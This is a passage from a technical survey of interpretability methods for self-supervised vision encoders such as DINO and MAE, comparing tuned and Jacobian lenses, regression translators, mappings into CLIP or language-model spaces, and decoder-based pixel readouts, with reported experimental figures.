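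A separate probe on the middle layer can distinguish day from night perfectly. A day-or-night probe on the last layer has nothing to learn from, so reusing it doesn't help. Nor does the tuned lens, because its target is the same for day and night. The other two translators both delete $t$ before a head can read it:

$$M = J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A researcher may want this when studying what contributes to the encoder's output, because information that a later block deletes shouldn't count.

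But the translators can also miss information that the encoder uses. If the later block replaced both numbers with their product, $st$, the final vector would depend on $s$ and $t$ equally. Neither is correlated with the product, so the regression would give both a weight of zero. The derivative of $st$ with respect to $s$ is $t$, which averages to zero over day and night photographs. The tuned lens would also fail, because no weighted sum of $s$ and $t$ helps to predict their product. Separate probes for $s$ and $t$ would still find both numbers.

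*What do your logits know?* tested vision-language models on questions such as whether an image contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything the researchers tested, including the colours of objects that the question didn't mention. The final logits for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. However, the researchers also applied a tuned lens to every layer and gave the resulting series of yes and no scores to another probe. This probe recovered much of the other information too, so a lens that predicts the output can retain a good deal that the final output leaves out.

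All five designs are limited when applied to the class token, because it gathers information from the patches block by block and a translator that takes only this token as input cannot recover what is still in the patches. Low scores in the early layers may therefore mean that the information is in other tokens.

### The tuned lens needs a head before anyone can train it

The tuned lens comes from research on language models. According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), it was partly inspired by linear probes that Alain and Bengio trained in 2016 on the intermediate layers of ResNets, a type of image classifier.

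*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduces the tuned lens to correct two faults of the logit lens. First, the logit lens leaves out everything that the remaining layers add, which is a problem if they add a large vector on average. The constant $a_\ell$ in the translator makes up for this. Second, the directions along which the vectors vary shift gradually from layer to layer, and the matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for that. Every translator starts as the identity, which leaves vectors unchanged, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

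To measure bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each layer's predictions over a large body of text and compared the resulting word frequencies with the final layer's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of the small and large Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and in models of up to 20 billion parameters it also had lower perplexity (roughly, the number of words a prediction is spread across). In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word was often the input word in more than half the layers.

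Most translators also worked on layers near the ones they were trained on, with only a modest loss. A lens trained on the language model LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, its divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

Later results are less favourable. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the image tokens inside four vision-language models, using 2,000 images. The share of tokens with interpretable readouts rose by 1.8 percentage points in one model and fell in the other three. In one of those three, the share rose in early layers but fell by 31 to 44 points in later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that training a lens to match the final output can hide intermediate steps, and cites evidence that the tuned lens skips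 these steps more than the logit lens does.

The tuned lens's usual loss, KL divergence, is undefined for a DINO or MAE encoder. KL divergence compares probabilities over the same list of outcomes, and these encoders produce a vector with no such list. Applying a softmax to the vector's 768 entries would not help, because the entries are not alternatives to one another and the probabilities would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If a probe is trained first, its class probabilities can serve as the target, and the translators can then be trained on unlabelled images.

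The translators then depend on the probe as well as the encoder. With a ten-class probe, the loss depends on only nine directions in the translated and normalised vector, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. This loss doesn't train the translator to preserve anything else, so a researcher who changes the classes has to train new translators, even though the encoder is the same.

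Separate probes are much larger than translators in language models but not in vision, so one of the original reasons for preferring a translator mostly disappears. A language model's vocabulary matrix has far more rows than a vector has entries, and Belrose and colleagues found that training such matrices took considerably longer and often gave worse predictions. For a base-size vision encoder, a translator matrix has about 590,000 weights and a new ImageNet classifier has 768,000. For DINOv2-giant, the translator is larger, with 2.4 million weights against 1.5 million.

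Joseph listed a tuned lens for vision transformers as an open problem on 13 March 2024, and proposed using it in place of the logit lens in Prisma's emoji maps to check whether the two gave similar results. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published tuned lens for a DINO or MAE encoder. However, researchers have used DINO models to try both of the translators that can be fitted without a head.

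### Translators fitted from one layer to another

*Jump to Conclusions* (2023) developed the regression translator for language models. The method runs many texts through a model, takes the vectors from two layers at a random position in each text, and fits a matrix that predicts the later layer's vector from the earlier layer's.

Fitting the translator before choosing a head loses less accuracy than one might expect. If the regression includes a constant term, $M_\ell h_\ell$ gives the best linear prediction, in squared error, of every entry of the final vector, and therefore of $w \cdot h_L$ for any class weights $w$. Only the final normalisation makes this inexact. The same translator can be used with an ImageNet probe, a scene classifier or a text head. But if there are fewer images than entries in the vector, a regression on class tokens can usually match the final vectors exactly and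 still fail on new images.

A good fit is also weak evidence of what a block computes. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found an almost perfectly linear relationship between consecutive layers of language models, with a similarity score of 0.99. The score was lower when they compared the earlier vector only with what the layer had added to it. Each layer adds little compared with the vector it receives, so much of the apparent linearity comes from copying that vector forward.

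The closest work on DINO encoders is *TOAST* (Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues, 2024). It makes vision transformers smaller by replacing whole blocks with a matrix, which it fits to 500 images and applies to every token. It then trains an ImageNet classifier on the shortened network. Removing one middle block of DINOv2-base lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 28.8%, but replacing that block with a matrix lowered it only to 73.0%.

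This block makes a large change to its input, but a fixed matrix can approximate most of that change. By contrast, leaving out the last block of the supervised DeiT-small lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Reusing a probe assumes that blocks leave the coordinates nearly unchanged, so it looks less safe for DINOv2 than for DeiT, at least in these blocks. The comparison is indirect because the experiment measured how well later blocks worked without the change, and no one applied a probe to the middle layer.

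Translators worked much less well when they spanned more blocks. Replacing four early blocks of DINOv2-base with one matrix reduced accuracy to 27.7%. Late blocks were the hardest to replace in DINOv2, and replacing the last block of the small model lowered ImageNet accuracy by 17.0%. That experiment is in effect a regression translator followed by a head, so it tests the design fairly directly. In DeiT, the earliest blocks were the hardest to replace and the latest were the easiest. DINOv2's late blocks may be harder to replace because its class token is still collecting information from the patches there, which a matrix applied to each token separately cannot do.

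More flexible translators didn't help. Cannistraci and colleagues replaced the last three blocks of a large supervised ViT with a matrix and got 74.45% accuracy, compared with 78.55% for the full model. A small nonlinear network in place of the matrix reached 74.46% with a residual connection and 70.19% without one. These networks learned from the same 500 images as the matrix, so they might do better than it with more data. The experiments didn't include MAE.

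### The Jacobian lens and the GPT-2 dispute

A regression can pick up a correlation between two features even when one doesn't influence the other. Suppose an early class token contains "water", but later blocks recognise a duck from its feathers without using that information. Ducks and water often occur together, so the regression learns to predict "duck" from "water". The derivative of the duck score with respect to "water" is zero, because changing "water" doesn't change the score. The Jacobian lens uses derivatives for this reason.

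Anthropic researchers introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the vector at one position would change the final vectors at that position and every later position. They averaged the resulting matrices over positions and 1,000 texts. The averaging is meant to separate a vector's general tendency to make the model say a word from its role in one particular text.

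At each layer, each row of $WJ_\ell$ is a direction associated with a word. The researchers define the J-space as the set of vectors that are sums of a few of these directions with non-negative weights. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts were mostly noise.

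In an independent test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. The experimenter gave 60 prompts to two versions of the model and measured how highly each lens ranked the word the model finally predicted. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium (355 million), where the median ranks at the remaining layer were almost the same. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the word in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43.

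An error in the code is unlikely to explain this. With the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$, the program gave exactly the same output as the logit lens, as it should, and its derivatives agreed with direct measurements. Calculating the averages from 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first positions of each text improved the ranks by up to a factor of 20, but the Jacobian lens still did worse at every layer. With all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries set to zero, the lens mostly returned commas, spaces and other common tokens, although the change had at first seemed to help.

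*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents the Jacobian lens as a way to find concepts that a model might put into words at some point, not necessarily in the next word, so ranking the next word is an unfavourable test. But the experimenter also scored both lenses on the five words after it, and the Jacobian lens lost there too. GPT-2 is also an especially good case for the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues report that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. The result shows that the Jacobian lens isn't always an improvement, but it is weak evidence about models as large as Sonnet.

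Vision encoders are closer in size to the models in the failed test. DINOv2-base has about 87 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 small. In Anthropic's comparisons, most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from effects on later words, and versions that counted only effects at the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. A class-token readout has no later words to predict. However, the block-replacement results suggest that coordinates change a good deal between DINOv2's layers, which would give a translator more to correct.

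The calculation is feasible for vision encoders. The natural target is the final class token, and the head is applied only after the derivatives are computed, so the same $J_\ell$ works with any classifier. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* trained linear ImageNet classifiers on 14 frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders and used the resulting J-spaces to compare the encoders with language models. That comparison was not meant to determine which of the five designs gives the most accurate account of a DINO encoder's layers. Determining that would require applying all five to the same encoder, then changing its internal vectors to see which lens best predicts the effect.

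## Second view: map the encoder into a space that has text

A lens built on a linear probe is limited to the categories in the probe's labels. An ImageNet probe has no weights for children, silk or photographs taken at night, and adding such a category requires labelled examples. CLIP's text encoder returns a direction for any phrase. If researchers can map a DINO or MAE vector into CLIP's space, or into the space of another text model, they can score it against any phrase without labelling images.

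This vocabulary is much wider than 1,000 classes, but the encoder's 768-entry vectors have at most 768 independent directions, so the scores for several thousand sentences overlap heavily. The wider vocabulary is useful because it offers a choice of directions, which can include colours, materials, places and numbers of objects.

### Why a simple map might be enough

Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, compared two encoders that had not been trained to agree, DINOv2 and a RoBERTa sentence encoder, on 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. They measured whether images that DINOv2 places close together have captions that the sentence encoder also places close together. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), equals 1 when the two patterns of similarity match perfectly. It was 0.72 with the correct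 captions, 0.46 with a fifth of the data shuffled, and 0.01 with all of it shuffled.

Maniparambil and colleagues also cite earlier work in which one linear layer, trained on three million image-caption pairs, connected frozen vision encoders to language models well enough for captioning and question answering. They infer that the two kinds of representation "differ only by a linear transformation". The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because a map can carry enough information to describe a scene and still lose a lot of other information.

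Moayeri and colleagues used a single linear layer for interpretation in Text-to-Concept (2023). Someone runs the same images through both encoders and trains the layer to turn the first encoder's final vector $z$ into CLIP's vector for the same image:

$$f(z) = Wz + b \approx z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$$

This needs no captions or labels, since CLIP's image encoder supplies the target. To score a sentence with text vector $t$, one takes its dot product with the mapped image:

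$$t \cdot f(z) = (W^\top t)\cdot z + t\cdot b$$

The vector $W^\top t$ is a direction in the first encoder's space, so it can serve as the class weights $w$ that DINO and MAE lack. Logit attribution then works as before, with $W^\top t \cdot c_i$ as the contribution of component $i$ to the sentence's score.

Because the map is trained only on final vectors, it can fit whole images well while its descriptions of the encoder's parts are arbitrary. Suppose one attention head adds $(0,t)$, where $t$ is now 1 by day and −1 at night, and a later head adds $(0,-t)$. The second entry of the final vector never varies, so training leaves the second column of $W$ undetermined. But any description of the first head depends entirely on that column.

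### RepDecompose: splitting the vector automatically

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) addressed this problem in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* by giving each component its own map. They applied the method to DINO, DINOv2 and several supervised models.

They first needed the contributions themselves. Gandelsman and colleagues had derived these by hand for CLIP, but a model such as Swin, which restricts attention to windows and merges patches between stages, would need a new derivation. RepDecompose instead uses the computation graph, the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps as it runs a model. The procedure starts at the final vector and works backwards, with a rule for each type of operation:

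1. At an addition, such as a block adding its output to the residual stream, decompose both inputs and combine the two lists of terms.
2. At a linear operation on one input, such as multiplication by a weight matrix, decompose the input and apply the operation to every term. Divide any constant equally among the terms.
3. Where a linear operation sums over tokens or joins attention heads, keep a separate term for each token or head.
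4. At a nonlinear operation, such as a softmax or the activation function inside an MLP, stop and keep the result as one term.

For an MLP, the walk goes back through the final normalisation, the addition and the MLP's second weight matrix, then stops at the activation function. The MLP's contribution is therefore its activations multiplied by that matrix. For attention, the walk continues through the output matrix to the attention weights and the vectors they multiply, which gives one term for each head and token. As usual, the standard deviation in the normalisation is held at its recorded value.

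The method also cuts the graph at the input of every attention and MLP layer, so the terms include only direct contributions. The tokens in these terms are the layer's inputs, which already contain information from other patches, so a heat map of them is only roughly a map of the image.

In base-size encoders, Balasubramanian and colleagues kept separate terms for the last five blocks, which have 60 attention heads and 5 MLPs. Their ablations had shown that the earliest layers contribute little directly, and they combined everything before those five blocks into one more term.

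### CompAlign: a separate map for each component

CompAlign trains one linear map $f_i$ per term. The mapped contributions should add up to a vector that points in the same direction as CLIP's:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert_F$$

The first part is the average cosine distance from CLIP's vector. The second penalises maps that are not rotations, and $\lambda$ was 1/768.

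Without the penalty, the loss would leave the separate maps badly underdetermined. For example, if two components always contribute the same vector $c$ and CLIP's vector is $2c$, maps that leave both contributions unchanged fit perfectly, but so do maps that double one contribution and delete the other. A researcher who got the second set of maps would wrongly conclude that the deleted component does nothing.

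Balasubramanian and colleagues wanted the maps to preserve the relative importance of features. If a component's output varies more with shape than with texture, it should still do so in CLIP's space. They stated this as two conditions:

- Within a component, if $\lVert u\rVert \le \lVert v\rVert$, then $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert \le \lVert f_i(v)\rVert$.
- Between components, if $\lVert u\rVert \le \lVert v\rVert$, then $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert \le \lVert f_j(v)\rVert$.

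They proved that these conditions force every $f_i$ to be a rotation, possibly with a reflection, multiplied by a scale factor that all the maps share. The proof is short. If $u$ and $v$ have equal length, each is no longer than the other, so by the first condition their images have equal length too. A linear map with this property stretches every vector by the same factor, $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert = c_i\lVert u\rVert$. Setting $u=v$ in the second condition, and then swapping $i$ and $j$, gives $c_i=c_j=c$. Lengths also determine dot products:

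$$u\cdot v = \tfrac14\left(\lVert u+v\rVert^2 - \lVert u-v\rVert^2\right)$$

Therefore $f_i(u)\cdot f_i(v) = c^2\,u\cdot v$ for every pair of vectors $u$ and $v$, so $f_i^\top f_i = c^2 I$. Although the conditions concern only the order of lengths, they also force $f_i$ to preserve all angles.

The theorem doesn't guarantee correct names. A rotation that swapped shape with texture would satisfy both conditions, so the cosine term determines the choice among rotations, and that term depends only on the sum. An exact rotation is also impossible if CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than the encoder's. In practice, the penalty brings the maps closer to rotations but doesn't make them exact.

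### How far to trust the component labels

DeiT-B/16, a supervised ViT, has its own classification head, so the researchers could check their labels against it. They ran TextSpan on each component with the head's class weights to get ten ImageNet class names as a reference. Then they mapped the component into CLIP's space and ran TextSpan again with CLIP's text vectors for the same classes. The match rate is the average share of the ten reference names that reappear in the second run.

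| Map from DeiT-B/16 to CLIP | Match rate | Cosine distance from CLIP's image vector |
|---|---|---|
| One shared linear map | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no rotation penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with the penalty (CompAlign) | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Two random lists of ten classes out of 1,000 would share about 1% of their names, so 0.185 is far above chance. It also means that more than eight of the ten names are usually different.

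Exact matching is a strict standard, because it counts "filing cabinet" as a miss even when the reference list is full of furniture. For one component, the native head gave wardrobe, medicine cabinet, desk, bathtub, dining table and other indoor items. CompAlign's list shared three names with it and added a filing cabinet and a bookstore, but also a snorkel, a red wolf, a Norwich terrier and a gyromitra (a mushroom). Someone reading that list might correctly guess that the component responds to interiors, but couldn't tell from the list that the wolf was a mistake. A match rate of 0.185 therefore gives some support to a broad theme across a list but very little to any single name.

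This check can't be run on DINO, which has no native class head. One of the published DINO classifiers could be used instead, but a match would then show only that two added readouts agree. The cosine distance can be computed for any encoder, but it is a poor substitute because, on DeiT, the rotation penalty raised the match rate by about a fifth and barely changed the distance. The reliability of the labels for DINO's components is therefore extrapolated from a supervised model.

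Images with outlined objects allow a more limited check that does work on DINO. Balasubramanian and colleagues made heat maps from the mapped contributions and the class name. These labelled 75.8% of pixels correctly, compared with 73.1% for the better of two earlier explanation methods. This tests whether the mapping puts a concept in the right place in the image, not whether each component has the right name.

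The paper ranks components by feature instead of giving each one a fixed label, because several components often encode the same feature and one component can encode several. For "location", it takes phrases such as "beach", "forest" and "city", and measures how closely a component's mapped output follows the full mapped vector along the directions of those phrases. To validate this ranking, the paper compares it with one based on how well each component's text similarities track CLIP's. For DINOv2, the rank correlation was 0.86 for location and 0.51 for shape. Both the map and the comparison ranking depend on CLIP, so a high correlation doesn't rule out errors that come from CLIP.

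### Text heads trained on a frozen DINOv2

Developers have also trained text readouts to let users search or segment images by typing phrases. DINOv2's official text head, dino.txt, keeps the vision encoder frozen and trains a text encoder from scratch to match it, using CLIP's loss on captioned images. Jose and colleagues found that this recipe alone gave unsatisfactory results on segmentation and retrieval, so they made two changes.

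"DINOv2 Meets Text" represents an image by joining its class token to the average of its patch tokens, which doubles the length of the vector (to 2,048 entries for ViT-L). A sentence's vector has the same length, and its second half can be compared directly with individual patches. Two trainable transformer blocks sit between DINOv2 and the comparison with text. Training took 50,000 steps and used a fraction of the compute needed to train CLIP.

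The extra blocks are a drawback for interpretability. In ViT-L they contain about 25 million weights, and they are meant to adapt the features to captioned web images, which differ from the images DINOv2 learned from. They also include attention, so a patch's match with "dog" may depend on information that the new blocks moved from another patch. The residual path still carries each DINOv2 component's contribution forward, but anything the two blocks add is computed by the readout rather than by DINOv2.

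Talk2DINO avoids this by mapping in the opposite direction. Barsellotti, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Talking to DINO*, keep both DINOv2 and CLIP's text encoder frozen, and train a small network that turns CLIP's text vector $t$ into a vector in DINOv2's patch space:

$$\psi(t) = W_b^\top \tanh(W_a^\top t + b_a) + b_b$$

For a base-size DINOv2, $\psi$ has about a million weights. $\psi$ is nonlinear, but it acts only on the text. Its output is a fixed direction in DINOv2's space, and a patch's dot product with that direction still splits exactly into contributions, apart from the final normalisation. Although Talk2DINO was designed for segmentation, this makes it a more suitable readout than dino.txt for logit attribution.

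Captions describe whole images, so training has to link each caption to the patches it describes. Barsellotti and colleagues do this with the attention maps between the class token and the patches in DINOv2's last layer. Each head's map gives a different weighted average of the patch vectors. The loss compares the caption with the average that matches it best, and otherwise works like CLIP's. They trained on about 80,000 COCO images, a small set by CLIP's standards. The resulting directions suit patch tokens, but they weren't trained to suit the class token.

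### Connecting the encoder to a language model

A language model can replace CLIP as the source of names. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VISTA, which trains a linear layer to turn each patch token from a frozen DINOv2, I-JEPA or CLIP encoder into an input for a frozen language model. Training used 595,000 image-text pairs, then 665,000 examples from an existing recipe for vision-language models.

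The names come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Other researchers had already trained such dictionaries on text and labelled their entries. Ordinary connector training doesn't ensure that image tokens resemble text tokens enough for the dictionary to describe them, so Kravets and colleagues added a second loss that penalizes tokens the dictionary reconstructs badly.

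They then asked another language model whether at least one of the three most active dictionary entries described something visible in the image. For DINOv2 connected to the language model Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was on average three times as high with the extra loss as without it. The test is lenient, since an image counts as a success even if two of the three entries describe nothing in it.

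Kravets and colleagues also checked whether the patch that most strongly activated an entry such as "cat" lay inside the box drawn around the cat. It did in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA and 20.1% for CLIP. CLIP's figure rose with larger language models but stayed well below DINOv2's.

As a causal test, they subtracted or added dictionary directions at an object's patches in 100 images. A judge model scored each new description from 0 for failure to 2 for a clean edit. With DINOv2, the average was 1.43 for removing an object and 1.46 for replacing it, compared with 0.22 and 0.06 when the connector was trained without the extra loss. The edits happen inside the language model, after DINOv2 has finished its computation, so they show that the language model uses the labelled directions but are weaker evidence about DINOv2 itself.

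### A rotation fitted on 30,000 pairs

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, tested how well a rotation alone can link separately trained image and text encoders. They took about 30,000 captioned photographs from the Flickr30k dataset and found the matrix $R$ that brings the image vectors $z_i$ closest to the vectors $t_i$ of their captions:

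$$\min_R \sum_i \lVert R z_i - t_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad RR^\top = I$$

If the image vectors have more dimensions than the text vectors, $R$ discards some image directions and rotates the rest. The text encoder in the comparison below has 109 million parameters and was trained on the texts that accompany 50 million web images, but not on any images. The figures show how often the correct caption ranked first among 1,000 for new photographs. Random guessing would give 0.1%.

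| Frozen image encoder | Class token alone | Class token and average patch |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 41.2% | Not reported |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 43.7% | Not reported |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 43.6% | 51.4% |
| DINOv3 ViT-H+/16 | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B/16 | 45.5% | 53.1% |

I-JEPA has no class token, and its two sizes reached 18.8% and 24.6% with averaged patch tokens. DINOv3 gains a lot from its patch tokens, so a text readout that uses only the class token misses information that a linear map could use.

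Balestriero and LeCun also compared the rotation with less constrained maps, and the results independently support CompAlign's penalty. They fed each map's output to a captioning model and scored the captions against human ones with CIDEr, a measure of shared phrases. An unrestricted linear map scored slightly higher than the rotation on Flickr, where both were fitted (0.531 against 0.504), but much lower on COCO (0.635 against 0.802). A two-layer network scored lower than the rotation on both. The less constrained maps had apparently learned regularities in the Flickr pairs that didn't hold elsewhere.

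Retrieval can work well without close alignment, because the right caption only has to score higher than 999 others. In one of Balestriero and LeCun's set-ups with DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a rotated image vector and its caption's vector was about 0.3, and in a stronger one it was 0.47. A component contributes a small part of the final vector, so its description could be wrong even when retrieval picks the right caption for the whole image. Balestriero and LeCun rotated only final vectors and did not try to label components.

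### Does the map import CLIP's concepts?

The main objection to this approach is that a map trained to predict CLIP's vectors may describe CLIP better than it describes DINO. Like a regression translator, the map can exploit correlations. If DINO's vector represented water but not ducks, the map could still predict CLIP's "duck" from the water, and the sentence "a photo of a duck" would score highly.

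The opposite error is also possible. Suppose an encoder's two entries represent animals and depth, while CLIP's represent animals and writing, and depth is unrelated to writing. The best unrestricted linear map and the best rotations are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\pm1\end{pmatrix}$$

The unrestricted map deletes depth, so no sentence can describe it. A rotation can't delete anything here, so it labels depth as writing or its absence. The constraint that makes CompAlign better at preserving a component's importance can therefore cause a concept to be mislabeled instead of omitted. Kravets and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in VISTA, where a rare visual concept without its own dictionary entry may activate a broader, less precise one.

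Balasubramanian and colleagues reply with an experiment that uses CLIP only to choose components. They selected components that scored high for one feature and low for others, then used those components' unmapped outputs to search for similar images. For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards and the "fabric" components retrieved other glossy bags. The search doesn't use CLIP's space, so the specialisation must already exist in the encoder. However, the evidence consists of selected examples, and the researchers adjusted the number of components for each image.

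They also removed the ten components most associated with location but not with birds from models classifying the Waterbirds photographs. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO and from 96.7% to 97.8% for DINOv2. The labels therefore helped to predict the effect of an intervention on DINO itself. But Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report what happens when ten random components are removed, and in CLIP, removing random heads also produced a sizeable gain.

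Replacing CLIP's text encoder with others also tests the objection. Balestriero and LeCun used a rotation fitted on the same 30,000 pairs to match DINOv2-base to several text encoders. CLIP's text encoder ranked the right caption first for 48.9% of images. A small encoder trained only on human-written Flickr captions did so for 34.6%, and the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B did so for 24.0%. Much of the link between DINOv2 and language therefore doesn't depend on CLIP.

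An image captioner that uses CLIP wrote two of the three texts for each image used to train the encoder in the table of retrieval results, so those results may partly depend on CLIP's knowledge. When Balestriero and LeCun trained a smaller version on the images' original web texts and paraphrases by a text-only model, retrieval with DINOv2-base fell from 33.9% to 23.3%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the original texts describe the images less literally, rather than because CLIP's knowledge was lost.

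They also found a rotation without any image-caption pairs, using a method by Schnaus and colleagues that matches the overall geometry of a set of images to that of an unrelated set of captions. Without CLIP, using DINOv2-base and the language model Qwen3-8B, this rotation allowed CIFAR-10 images to be classified by class name with 83.4% accuracy, where chance is 10%. That result is for whole images, not components. The direct test for component labels would be to fit CompAlign once to CLIP and once to a text encoder trained without CLIP, then check whether DINO's components get the same names. None of these researchers ran that test.

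The largest DINOv3 models have directions that can be named without a map. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed words onto 96 photographs. From the encoder's vector for each result, they subtracted its vector for the same photograph with the lettering scrambled. They averaged these differences for each word, then subtracted the average over all words to get a "word direction". They compared the word directions with the average vector for photographs of each ImageNet class, after subtracting the average over all classes.

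The test used 200 words, each naming one of 1,000 classes. In DINOv3-H, the correct class was among the ten closest to the word for 64.5% of the words, compared with 85.5% in CLIP and 1% by chance. The 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 scored 32.5%. DINOv3-H was trained to imitate this larger model, and Gjølbye and colleagues can't explain why the larger model does worse. Leaving out photographs with detectable text barely changed the alignment in DINOv3-H.

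Some related words were also close together. In both models, 60% of country names had their capital among the ten nearest of 1,560 other items, compared with 55% in CLIP. The rate for synonyms was much lower, at 6% in DINOv3-H and 10% in the 7-billion-parameter model, so the vocabulary is patchy. Its origin is uncertain. DINOv3's training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, and the model may have learned from writing in them. If so, its training included more language than the absence of captions suggests.

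These directions belong to the encoder's own space, so they can't come from CLIP, and they could serve as the $w$ in direct logit attribution. They aren't available for most encoders. In every DINOv2 and MAE model tested, the named class was among the ten closest for at most 1.5% of words, about what an untrained network would give.

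## Third view: read the encoder through its own outputs

A third approach needs neither the labelled images that probes use to name concepts nor the other model that text maps use. Researchers read the encoder through the outputs it produced during training, such as MAE's pixels or DINO's prototype scores, or they compare each internal vector with the encoder's final vector.

The main argument for this approach is that any list of names is incomplete. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) point out that visual representations cover far more than class labels, and that researchers who train many probes must still choose which features to probe for. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) similarly object to judging self-supervised encoders only by classification accuracy,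 which reveals little about what else the vectors contain.

Some experimental evidence also supports this view. In the supervised ViT that Vilas and colleagues studied, scores from the model's own head predicted which patches mattered to its decision, but scores from probes did not. However, that head produced the decision. People who use MAE and DINO discard the training heads, so information those heads don't use could still matter to these users.

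### Pixels from MAE's decoder

The simplest version of this idea for MAE passes an intermediate layer's tokens through the final normalisation and then the decoder:

$$\mathrm{picture}_\ell = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

*DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for language and speech models with a separate encoder and decoder. Applied to MAE, it produces a picture instead of a sentence. MAE's demonstration checkpoint includes the decoder's weights, though the standard downloads omit them. Anyone could train a new decoder on the frozen encoder, but that decoder would be an added readout.

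The decoder learned only to fill in patches that the encoder hadn't received. Fu, Lian and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking Patch Dependence for Masked Autoencoders* that training discards the decoder's predictions for visible patches. If a researcher runs the encoder on a whole image, as users normally do, every patch is visible, so the decoder wasn't trained to make any of these predictions. Hiding 75% of a 196-patch image restores the training conditions, but the reconstruction then depends on how the encoder handles the 49 patches left.

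Intermediate layers pose a further problem because the decoder was trained only on vectors from the last encoder block. Langedijk and colleagues saw this problem in a small model that solves logic formulas with 93% accuracy. When they gave its decoder vectors from the first two of six encoder layers, the answers often included variables that weren't in the formula. The answers were correct less often than the 29% expected from random answers in the right format. The decoder produced correctly formatted answers even from random noise. An MAE decoder might likewise draw a plausible patch from a vector that contains little information about the image.

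The method worked better on later layers. But when Langedijk and colleagues asked three sizes of the language model Flan-T5 for the capitals of 193 countries, with the names capitalised normally, every size did better using an intermediate encoder layer than using the last one.

Adjusting the vectors before they enter the generator can help. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, worked with models that produce both text and images. They took the vector of a word in a question and had the model's own image generator draw it. For a question about the continent where the biggest land animal lives, the picture should show an elephant. They matched the vector to the layer $R$ where it would enter the drawing request:

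$$v = \mu_R + s_R\,\frac{D(h_\ell-\mu_\ell)}{\lVert D(h_\ell-\mu_\ell)\rVert}$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_R$ are the average vectors at the two layers, $D$ rescales each entry to its usual spread at layer $R$, and $s_R$ is the usual distance from the average there. Across three models, the pictures showed the unnamed object for 33% of correctly answered questions. Copying the vector unchanged gave 25%, an average Jacobian gave 27%, and applying only the final normalisation gave 11%. The correction requires averages and spreads but no labels, so a researcher could calculate it for an MAE encoder from ordinary images, but we don't yet know whether it would help there.

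*MIM-Refiner* (Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues, 2024) compared reconstruction loss with nearest-neighbour classification accuracy at each block of MAE's encoder. In the middle blocks, accuracy rose steeply while the loss hardly improved. A pixel readout would therefore show little change in the blocks where images of the same class move closer together.

### How much the decoder contributes to the picture

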